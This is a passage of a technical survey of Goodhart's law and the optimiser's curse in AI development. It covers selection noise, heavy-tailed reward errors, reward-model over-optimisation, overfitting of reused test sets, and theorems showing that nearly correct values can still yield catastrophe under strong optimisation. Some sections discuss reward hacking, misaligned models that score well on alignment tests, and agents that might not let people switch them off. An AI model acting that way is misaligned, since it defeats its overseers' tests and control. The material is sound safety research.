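In this case a larger search keeps finding better candidates, so the developer has no reason to search less. She goes wrong only if she mistakes the top candidate's score for its true quality. For example, if she had decided to release no model with a quality below 3, she would release the top scorer of 100 candidates because it scored 3.5, although its true quality is probably well below 3.

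Smith and Winkler propose moving each score towards the average before using it, with noisier scores moved further. Here the developer would halve each score's distance from the average, which corrects the winner's score without changing the ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, the correction can also change the ranking, since a reliable 3 may be better evidence than an unreliable 3.5. Ben-Haim objects that this correction requires knowing how quality and error are distributed, and a developer often doesn't know that.

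### Errors with heavy tails

The shape of the error distribution matters most at the extremes. On a bell curve, large values quickly become rare. An error above 6 has a chance of about 1 in a billion, while quality and error both exceed 3 in about 1 candidate in 550,000. A candidate with a total score of 6 therefore usually has both high quality and a large error.

Other distributions have heavy tails, which means that the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Returns on financial investments are a standard example. A very high total then usually comes from one enormous value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a search that accepts only candidates scoring above some threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of quality,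 the average quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted candidates rises without limit.

In an invented example with the same bell curves, one candidate in a thousand gets 10 extra points from a scoring glitch. Among 100 candidates there is usually no glitch, and the winner's true quality averages 1.6, slightly less than before. Among 3,000, a candidate with a glitch wins 95% of the time, and the winner's average true quality falls to 0.6. Among 10,000, about ten candidates have the glitch, and selecting the highest score among them raises the average to 1.1. With a heavy-tailed error the recovery never lasts, because bigger searches keep finding rarer and larger glitches.

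El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Going from 100 to 3,000 candidates in the example is harmful in this sense, although the winner is still better than a random candidate. An independent error can never make the winner worse than random on average, because a better candidate always has a better chance of winning. "Catastrophic" in the title by Kwa and colleagues therefore means that the search achieves nothing. That would still be a bad result for a developer who wanted an unusually well-aligned model, because she would have an ordinary model with a very high score.

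The KL penalty also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose that 1 answer in t³ has a reward above t, so that one in a billion has a reward above 1,000. A model that learned to give those answers 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. It could gain as much by giving answers with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times, at a divergence of only 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for every heavy-tailed reward, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence. Training won't necessarily find such a model, but the penalty doesn't protect against it.

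### Errors that depend on quality

The threshold results assume that errors are independent of quality, which is hard to believe. People grading a model's answers may misjudge an honest answer slightly in either direction but consistently overrate one written to impress them. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and they found that an obvious way to weaken the assumption fails.

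In their counterexample, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within 1 of the average have scores with a large bell-shaped error, and all other candidates have exact scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, so this looks safer than adding noise to every score. But an outstanding candidate needs a quality of 6 to score 6, which is a one-in-a-billion event, while a middling one needs only a lucky error. The highest scores therefore go to middling candidates, and no amount of search brings the average quality of the winners much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the winners crowd towards the upper end of the middling range, which makes it 1.)

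The same effect could undermine a test for alignment. The previous section noted that a reliable test would rank misaligned models last, which makes a larger search safer. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is bad, that good models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that bad models' mean score is 3 points lower. The middle column below assumes that bad models' scores vary as much as good models' scores, and the right-hand column assumes that they vary twice as much, perhaps because some bad models are much better than others at looking good.

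| Models compared | Chance that the winner is bad, equal variation | The same chance, bad models vary twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 0.00001% | 0.35% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 36% |

A small search helps in both cases. In the right-hand column, searching over a thousand models is no safer than picking one at random, and a larger search is less safe. A developer could not tell from experience with a few dozen models which column applied to her, because the two differ mainly in how the very best scores arise.

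### Reward models

The best-known evidence that optimising an imperfect score eventually makes results worse comes from reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported that optimising hard against small reward models first improved true performance and then reduced it. They called this over-optimisation.

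Kwa and colleagues later tested whether heavy-tailed errors could be the cause. They had one reward model score 16,000 passages from a chat model, and two score 30,000 sequences of random text. The rewards mostly resembled a bell curve, although one of the random-text tests was ambiguous. Because random samples reveal little about extremes, they also used an attack method to search for text with the highest reward. The best result was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. They found no sign of heavy tails, but they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

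Light-tailed errors cannot explain the over-optimisation that Gao's group found if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors depend on quality, with high-scoring answers containing features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao's group used, may have had heavier tails than the public ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed the problem mathematically without assuming independence. They concluded that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed, and gave an example with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation does occur. Their first conclusion seems to conflict with the counterexample above, where both tails are light and dependence turns an unlimited gain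 into a limited one, but it presumably covers other kinds of dependence. A developer therefore can't judge from the tails alone whether her score is safe to optimise; she also needs to know how its errors arise.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), researchers at Meta and Microsoft, measured the curse directly in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrites the instruction it works from. Each round, it sees the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The program scores these on a selection set of test questions, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. The loop uses the same selection set for all 20 rounds. To measure how good the instructions really are, Hu and Tang test them on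 600 held-out questions that the loop never uses.

The main experiments used two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). The starting instruction was one short sentence, and on TREC at least three quarters of the first-round rewrites improved on it. After the first improvement, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the instruction they would replace, and on average rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. With 16 selection questions, the real lead of a round's top-scoring rewrite over that round's average was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead, compared with 50% in the bell-curve example.

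Hu and Tang then fixed five hypotheses in advance and carried out 336 new runs. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Gaps of this size are unsurprising, since the standard error for an accuracy of 50% is about 12 points with 16 questions and about 3 points with 256. On Banking77, the loop with 16 questions appeared to improve by 12.5 points, but its held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

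More accurate scores led to better choices on some tasks. On TREC, using 256 selection questions instead of 16 raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the extra questions made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

If most changes do harm and small tests exaggerate their benefits, a stricter rule for accepting changes ought to help. Hu and Tang tried three:

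- a standard significance test, which accepts a rewrite only if its lead is unlikely to be luck;
- a Bayesian rule that shrinks each lead by an amount estimated in earlier runs;
- a rule that picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.

None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind and the split-half rule 1.6 points behind, and both differences could be due to chance. The significance test rejected so many changes that it lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC. The study would probably have detected an average improvement of 3 points or more from the Bayesian rule, but it could have missed a smaller one.

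Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance may be stricter than it looks. An instruction that won by luck keeps its inflated score, so a later rewrite has to beat that score on the same questions. This would reject many harmful changes, but it could also stop a better instruction from replacing a lucky one. The experiments did not isolate the cause, but the results fit this explanation. When a rewrite replaced an instruction that had already won a round, the gain was exaggerated less than predicted by a model that assumed fresh questions.

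The exaggeration also appeared with a newer model and in tools that developers use. With Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction and choosing on 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77 in the four planned runs per task, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With GEPA, a program that evolves instructions based on their failures, the reported gains were 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. GEPA did not find better instructions when it had more selection questions. The scores were more accurate, but the search was smaller: GEPA could examine only 9 programs with 256 questions, even with more than twice the budget, compared with 91 programs with 16 questions.

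Hu and Tang scored the first instruction and a late one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This check took a tenth of the resources that the search did. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains.

These experiments measured accuracy on simple tasks with clear answers, and Hu and Tang did not test agents or programming. An alignment test with 16 scenarios would be at least as noisy. Some candidates might also do well on it for the wrong reasons, which does not happen with instructions for sorting bank messages.

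### What fresh tests can prove

A developer can correct for the curse by testing more, and in the simplest case she needs only a little more testing. Suppose she has N models, fixed before the tests begin. She tests each on n inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use and picks one that never failed. A model's failure rate is the share of inputs on which it fails.

A model with a failure rate of *p* passes all n tests with probability (1 − *p*)^n, which is at most e^(−*p*n). The chance that at least one of N models passes all n tests despite a failure rate of *p* or more is therefore at most N × e^(−*p*n). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for *p* gives ln(N/0.05)/n. With 95% confidence, the chosen model's failure rate is at most that number.

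| Models compared | Highest plausible failure rate after n tests without a failure | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.9/n | 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8/n | 168,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 23.7/n | 237,000 |

Comparing a thousand models instead of one makes the required number of tests per model 3.3 times as large, and comparing a billion makes it 8 times as large. These figures hold whether the models fail together or separately. The developer can use the same tests for every model and choose among those that pass by any rule, even one that favours hidden flaws. In the previous section, a search over N candidates could multiply a known failure rate by N. Here the developer tests the models themselves, and the required number of tests per model grows only logarithmically with N.

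The table gives the number of tests per model, so running 99,000 tests on each of a thousand models takes 99 million runs. She needs far fewer runs if she chooses a model by other means and tests only the winner, on 30,000 inputs that played no part in the choice. But if the winner fails and she tests the runner-up on the same inputs, she has to count every model she was prepared to try.

A similar formula covers models that sometimes fail. If N models are each run on n tests, then with 95% confidence, no model's true failure rate exceeds its measured one by more than the square root of ln(N/0.05)/(2n). For 10,000 tests, this margin is 1.2 percentage points with one model and 2.2 with a thousand. The formulas are of little use when a failure is so rare that nobody could run enough tests, which a later section discusses.

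### Tests that do not resemble use

The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the test, and it holds only if each test shows what the model did. Developers often rely on another model's estimate of what the model did, and testing on new inputs does not remove the errors in that estimate.

Business research has the same problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers that used data to design better decisions, such as which customers should get a discount. All but two estimated the benefit with a predictive model, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. Some split their data, so that one model chose the decisions and another, trained on separate data, evaluated them. This removes errors due to chance but not systematic errors that both models share, which can be negligible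 on past decisions and large on the unusual decisions that a search tends to select.

To see how large the effect could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data built so that no placement method could beat random assignment. When they evaluated a published method in the published way, the estimated gain in employment was about 60%. Estimated gains in studies with real data had ranged from 22% to 75%. The same kind of evaluation could therefore have produced those estimates even if there were no real gains, though this does not prove the gains false. The remedy is to use real outcomes from people whose random placement happened to match what the new method would have chosen. After hearing the criticism, one of the refugee research groups produced estimates of this kind to support its claimed gains.

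The drawback of this remedy is that few past cases match a policy that differs greatly from the old one. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), found that the policy most likely to pass such a test stays close to existing practice and makes a small, well-supported improvement. A quantiliser similarly keeps its guarantee by staying close to ordinary behaviour.

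In one engineering study, researchers could check the estimates. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, had search programs and AI agents design aircraft wings. A learned model rated each wing in about a second, and a detailed airflow simulation, averaging 30 processor-hours, checked selected ones. The learned model was trained only on wings for which the simulation worked, and it often predicted excellent results for wings on which the simulation failed. Of 6,629 simulation requests, 4,009 returned no valid score. Programs trained to predict these failures were also less dependable on wings that a search had proposed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.41 and 0.75 on those wings, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 on ordinary ones. A wing might still fly even if its simulation failed, but the model's prediction for it is unsupported.

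### Tests that the search reuses

The formula also requires that nobody changes the candidates in response to the results. A developer who tests a model, adjusts it and tests it again on the same inputs violates this condition. Automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that run such experiments themselves, could do this far more often than people.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone with no knowledge of the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. The best sheet will score about 55%. If she learns the score of every sheet, she can reverse all the answers on each sheet that scored below 50%, then answer every question by majority vote among the sheets. The resulting sheet will score about 79% on this test and 50% on any other. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions in 2015. Although she submits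 only 1,001 sheets, the last one depends on which of the others scored below 50%, so it is one of up to 2^1,000 sheets she might have submitted. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693, which is too large for a test of 1,000 questions to rule out a high score by chance.

The damage depends on how much each result influences the rest of the search. In Hu and Tang's confirmatory runs, selection-set results were used only to choose, in each round, whether to keep the current instruction or adopt one of four others. Twenty rounds with five possible outcomes each allow about 10^14 different instructions, if the model's random choices are fixed beforehand. The term ln(N/0.05) is then about 35, compared with 7.4 for 80 instructions written in advance. An adaptive search over 80 candidates therefore needs as large a correction as a fixed search over a hundred trillion. A few thousand test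 questions are still enough to allow for that correction, but 16 or 256 provide little evidence.

Test-makers can therefore protect a test by revealing less. Blum and Hardt proposed a competition leaderboard that announces a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. In *The reusable holdout*, also from 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed checking researchers' results on their own data against a held-out set. The researchers would see the held-out result, with some noise added, only if the two results clearly differed. Both methods let people use the same test many more times, though not indefinitely, before its results become misleading.

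Training on the test inputs is the extreme case, since gradient descent can in principle reach any setting of a model's weights. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 78 billion. The formula would require about 800 trillion tests to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Trained networks have usually done far better on new inputs than we would expect from such a count, but the formula does not guarantee that the next one will. If the developer keeps 30,000 inputs out of training and uses them once, on the finished model, N is 1 again, however many settings the training could have reached.

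## Nearly correct values in a system that optimises strongly

A deployed system also performs a search if it can bring about many different states of the world and works towards the one it values most. In this section, a candidate is a state of the world, and the assurance is that the system's values agree with human values in almost every state.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved several theorems about when such an assurance still allows the worst possible outcome. In their model, researchers train an agent, verify that its values are close enough to human values, and then let it optimise the world. This check is better than any real one because it never makes a mistake and applies to the agent's actual values rather than its behaviour in tests.

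Human values are a function f that gives each state x a value f(x), and the agent's values are another function g. An optimiser takes a function to optimise, a starting probability for every state, and a number k for its power. At k = 0 it leaves the probabilities unchanged. When it optimises g, increasing k never lowers the average value of g, and as k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where g is at or near its maximum. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × g(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

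Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if pursuing it with ever more power brings average human value down to that of the worst state. This must happen for every optimiser and every starting distribution, so a function that leads only some optimisers to disaster doesn't count. A weaker version, η-catastrophic, only requires human value to end up at or below some level η.

### One wrong state can be enough

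The simplest version has a finite number of states, |X|, and a scale on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best. The agent passes the check if its values, g, differ from human values, f, in at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose people consider no state perfect, so f is always below 1, and don't value all states equally. Then a catastrophic function passes whenever β is at least 1/|X|. One such function matches human values everywhere except in the worst state, which it values at 1. If β is smaller, only exactly human values pass.

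Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, yet it will cause a crash. Agreement of 75% is low, but the same problem occurs on larger railways even when agreement is much higher. Twenty two-way switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so an agent with 99.99% agreement may still differ on 104 of them. At 99.9999% it may differ on one, which is enough to cause a crash. A tester who checked 30,000 settings at random would have only a 3% chance of including that one.

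The condition is easier to meet if people consider some states perfect. With K perfect states, and human values that take at least three levels, a catastrophic function passes only if β is at least (K + 1)/|X|. Such a function has to undervalue all K perfect states and overvalue the worst one, since otherwise some optimisers would settle on a perfect state. On the larger railway, 99.99% agreement rules out a catastrophic function if at least 104 settings are perfect.

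This offers only limited reassurance. An agent that values the perfect settings correctly but also rates the worst crash at 1 has no preference between them, so it may choose the crash. Its values avoid counting as catastrophic only because it may also choose a perfect setting. The protection also depends on ratings being capped at 1. If the agent could rate the crash at 2, that one error would again be enough to make its values catastrophic, however many perfect settings there were.

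The theorems describe what happens as power grows without limit, and an example shows how the agent's behaviour changes along the way. Suppose human values for the million settings range evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the agent shares them all except that it rates the worst crash at 1. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all settings equally likely then behaves as follows.

| Power (k) | Chance of the worst crash | Average human value |
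|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.31 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Up to a power of 50, more optimisation makes the railway better, and someone watching it would probably never see the crash. At a power of 100, the crash is by far the most likely outcome.

### How likely such values are

The existence of a catastrophic function among those that pass doesn't mean that training is likely to produce it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that under a strict check the most natural functions would be well aligned. Estimating the danger requires knowing how often training produces each possible value function. Trained networks seem more likely to learn simple functions, which might help. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of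 any one function arbitrarily high or low.

The damage depends heavily on the kind of error, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the agent is wrong about 104 random settings of the larger railway and gives each a random value between 0 and 1. At least one of these values will almost certainly exceed 0.9, the most that any setting is really worth, so the setting the agent ranks highest will almost certainly be one it has misjudged. Because the misjudged settings are random, the human value of the one it chooses averages 0.45. On average, the agent does no better than if it had set the switches by coin toss, which is bad for a railway but not the worst possible result.

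Suppose instead that the agent is wrong about every setting, but never by more than 0.01. It would fail the check completely, but the result would be within 0.02 of the best, because the agent can underrate the best setting by at most 0.01 and overrate its own choice by at most 0.01. Garrabrant's slightly misplaced target is an error of this kind.

An assurance that values are "99.99% correct" is therefore ambiguous. If it means that no state's value is off by more than 0.01%, strong optimisation does little harm as measured by those values. If it means that one state in 10,000 can have any value, strong optimisation can lead to any outcome.

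### Worlds that vary continuously

Cross and colleagues next consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous, with no sudden jumps, and both reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The agent passes if, at a randomly sampled point, the chance that its value differs from the human value by more than a tolerance α is below β.

This check allows small errors and restricts only large ones, but some catastrophic function always passes it, whatever the human values are and however small α and β are. The proof takes the human values, adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and slightly lowers the other high values so that the tip of the spike is the only maximum. A narrower spike is less likely to be sampled, but a strong optimiser still finds its tip.

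The theorem requires that no single point has a positive chance of being sampled. If there were only one worst state and the researchers always checked it, the agent could not rate it highest. But the agent could still rate a state very close to it highest, so checking it would help very little.

As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, such a spike would be an unnatural result of training. Assuming that values change gradually makes the spike detectable in worlds with few dimensions, but not in worlds with many. Suppose that neither function changes by more than 10 units of value per unit of distance, and that α is 0.1. An agent that rates the worst state at 1 must then be wrong by more than 0.1 everywhere within a distance of 0.045. In a one-dimensional world sampled evenly, that is at least 4.5% of all states, and a check with β at 1% would detect it. In a world with 20 dimensions, the same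 region can be less than 1 part in 10^28 of all states, and no feasible check could be strict enough to detect it.

### Objectives that leave something out

Errors in an agent's values can be systematic rather than scattered over arbitrary states. For example, designers often give an agent an objective that includes only some of the things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analysed this case. In its model, each state has several attributes, people want more of every attribute, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes.

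One example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective.

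Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2, that diversity and well-being start at about 6.8, and that nothing can fall below zero. The total of the four is then 17.6. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, its own score rises throughout, but the total rises only until it reaches 20, where all four attributes are 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 and the total falls to 14.1.

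If the agent's optimisation settles at some state, the omitted attributes end up at their lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This alone doesn't prove that the result is bad, since the omitted attributes might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added a condition called compactness, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, any incomplete objective eventually pushes human value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness holds, for example, when each attribute brings less value per unit of resources as it increases, under some further technical assumptions.

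*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examined when maximising a proxy is harmful, and found compactness both too weak and too strong to identify those cases. It is too weak because the omitted attributes may have a minimum. In one example, value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. An agent that maximises only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total value of about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, but better than one of (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases. It is too strong because it excludes any value function with a lower limit, and incomplete objectives can still do harm under such functions.

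Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in the best possible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the current one. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

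The recommendation example narrowly satisfies Actual Balance, since the best possible total without any diversity is 17.3 and the starting total is 17.6. If revenue and engagement started at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, the starting total would be 16 and the condition would fail, but the system would still end lower, at 14.1. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary. It considers states in which one omitted attribute is at its minimum, while the agent drives every omitted attribute to its minimum.

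These conditions are more useful than compactness because they concern the world as it is. People can ask whether life without any privacy, say, would be worse than life today, whatever they gained in other ways. But as Neth notes, all these results are about the long run. They don't show how far a system can optimise an incomplete objective before it starts to do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. In the first, the agent keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the second, people revise the objective over time, always including the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent can waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because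 it might sacrifice a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another.

Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything, but these remedies require them to measure or control every attribute. He prefers to let the agent optimise until things get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. This requires less knowledge, but people would have to notice the decline in time and know what caused it, and the agent would have to let them switch it off. In the railway table above, a decline would be easy to miss until it was nearly complete.

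### The right attributes at the wrong rates

Neth also pointed out that a proxy can include everything that matters and still weigh it wrongly. Cross and colleagues took up this case. Their agent cares about exactly the attributes that people care about, and wants more of each, but it may trade them off differently. When the set of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic function of this kind exists if and only if people value some point on the Pareto frontier at η or less. (The Pareto frontier consists of the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.)

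In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With a fixed budget, it can serve a few excellent meals or many poor ones. For every point on the frontier, there is some agent that wants more of both and would choose that point, even the one where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and no customer is satisfied.

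The condition offers weak protection, but it excludes some disasters. The agent will never waste food when it could serve another meal or please another customer. It can reach the very worst state only if that state is on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider unnatural.

The size of the loss depends on how wrong the rates are. Suppose people value 2a + b, the agent values a + 2b, and the two attributes can add up to at most 10. The agent puts everything into b, which gives people a value of 10 when 20 was possible. If the squares of a and b can add up to at most 100 instead, the agent chooses a mixture that gives people 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. If people value 1.01a + b and the agent values a + 1.01b, then under the first limit the agent still puts everything into b when people would put everything into a, but the loss is only 1%. The theorem permits extreme outcomes because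 it sets no limit on how wrong the rates can be. Showing that each weight was within a few percent of the correct one would give a developer much better assurance than showing only that the agent cared about all the right things.

### Rewards learned from data

Developers rarely write down a system's values. Instead, they often optimise the system for the score of a reward model. The usual evidence that a reward model is good is a low average error on test data, but developers want low regret, meaning a small difference between the best possible result and the result of optimising the learned reward.

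An agent can have low average error and still have high regret. On the larger railway, an agent that is wrong by 1 about the worst crash and right about everything else has an average error of less than one in a million, but its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

A low enough average error does guarantee low regret if the test data cover every state. Suppose each state makes up at least a fraction d of the test distribution, and the average size of the error is ε. Regret can't exceed the size of the error at the best state plus its size at the state the agent chooses. Both errors have a weight of at least d in the average, so regret is at most ε/d. For the million railway settings, sampled equally, guaranteeing that regret is at most 0.1 requires an average error of about one ten-millionth. The guarantee becomes useless as the number of states grows.

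A developer can also get a guarantee by limiting how far the system moves from the data. In best-of-N selection, no answer becomes more than N times as likely as before. If ε now stands for the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), the average error in the chosen answer's reward is at most ε × √N. With ε at 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1 for 10,000. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a proof that the regret of best-of-N can grow at about this rate. As N grows, the chosen answer also beats a random one on the learned reward more often, so a developer who watched only that win rate would see steady progress.

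*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a similar limit into training. It starts from a reference policy (an existing way of acting) and a proxy that correlates with the true reward to a stated degree. The agent maximises a cautious estimate of its true improvement over the reference policy, which includes a penalty for moving away from that policy. If the stated correlation is right, the estimate never exceeds the true improvement, so an agent with a positive estimate does better than the reference policy. However, the correlation is hard to verify because nobody can measure the true reward directly.

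Some errors in a reward matter much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies them by their effect on policy-gradient training, which makes a model more likely to give outputs with high rewards. Full optimisation can end at a bad output if that output has a higher reward than the best one. If the bad output has only a middling reward, training can still stall near it for a time. A test that averages errors over all outputs doesn't distinguish these errors from harmless ones about outputs that the model would never settle on.

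For an agent that acts over a long time, even a modest error in a single reward can be serious. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a terminal goal, which is valuable in itself and has a large reward M, or an instrumental goal, which is only a means to it. The learned reward is correct except that it gives M/20 for being at the instrumental goal. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent is sent back to a common state for a very long time, so its average reward is tiny. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, where it collects M/20 at every step. The earlier rule that errors of at most α reduce the average reward by at most 2α still holds, but it gives no protection here because the error of M/20, though small compared with M, is larger than the best achievable average.

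### Agents that do not maximise a grade

All these results assume an agent that ranks outcomes by a single function and seeks the highest-ranked one. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that designers should avoid building such agents. He criticises two designs in particular. In one, an actor proposes plans solely to get high ratings from a grader. In the other, the system searches all possible plans for the one with the highest rating. Both push the system towards plans that the grader overrates, which is a severe form of the optimiser's curse. He doubts that anyone can build a grader without such weaknesses, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

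Turner illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard at school, and the other wants to work hard at school. At first they behave alike. As the first child becomes cleverer, he discovers that other things also raise his mother's ratings, and eventually that a persuasive enough argument raises them more than any work could. The second child has no reason to look for such an argument, because finding it wouldn't involve working hard at school.

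On this view, values are influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. They also affect which plans an agent thinks of. Such values can have gaps. For example, someone who loves sweets still loves them after losing one of the many habits that make up that love. An agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own thinking would expect to make fewer of them if it fooled itself, so it would avoid plans likely to fool it.

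Turner's argument holds for errors of judgement, where an agent expects a plan to produce diamonds and it doesn't, because the agent has its own reasons to avoid such errors. But in the theorems of Cross and colleagues, g is what the agent values, and no grader is involved. An agent that rates the train crash at 1 has made no mistake by its own standards, so reflecting on its own thinking would give it no reason to stop.

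The theorems may still not apply to Turner's agent, because its search is limited. Someone who considers three or four plans suggested by experience is not an optimiser in the sense defined above, since nothing forces the outcome towards the top of a ranking of all states. An agent that looked at 1,000 random settings of the larger railway and chose its favourite would have only a 0.1% chance of finding the worst crash. Quantilisers offer a similar protection. But Turner's agent doesn't pick its plans at random. If its values influence which plans it thinks of, an agent that valued the crash would probably think of it sooner than a random search would find it.

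A critic made a related objection in a discussion of Turner's argument. Any agent that achieves a lot must select its plans strongly for something, and the values it uses to select them could be slightly wrong. A trainer might have rewarded an agent for pictures of diamonds that she mistook for real ones, or for thoughts of pretty, transparent stones, and the agent might later fill the world with pictures or clear quartz. Even an agent with the right goal might test the limits of that goal. If it ran diamond factories, it would gain from any process that saved energy but added a few impurities, and it would have to decide how impure a diamond can be. The critic added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as it is robust enough that this particular agent can't find its errors.

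Turner replied that arguments from imperfect values to disaster rely on assumptions that hold only for graders. He thinks an agent with an ordinary person's current values would do about as well as one with the values that person would reach after long reflection. The critic largely agreed, provided the agent was intelligent and careful, but thought the hard part was giving an agent such values. With Turner's design, a developer would not have to build a grader with no exploitable errors, but she would still need to find out what her agent had come to value. Its agreement with people in 99.99% of situations would not tell her whether it wanted diamonds or clear quartz.

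## Using an alignment test as a filter or as a training target

A developer who wants to know what her model values will usually test it for alignment. If it fails, she can discard it and train another, which makes the test a filter, or she can use the result to train the model further until it passes, which makes the test a training target. In this section, the candidates are trained models, except in the last study, where they are training methods.

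In 2025, alignment researchers debated an invented example in which the same test gives a 50% chance of an aligned model when used as a filter and about 10% when used as a training target. The example's author was answering people who thought a developer who detects misalignment must either stop building AI, which seemed implausible, or train against the detector, which seemed doomed.

### Discarding the models that fail

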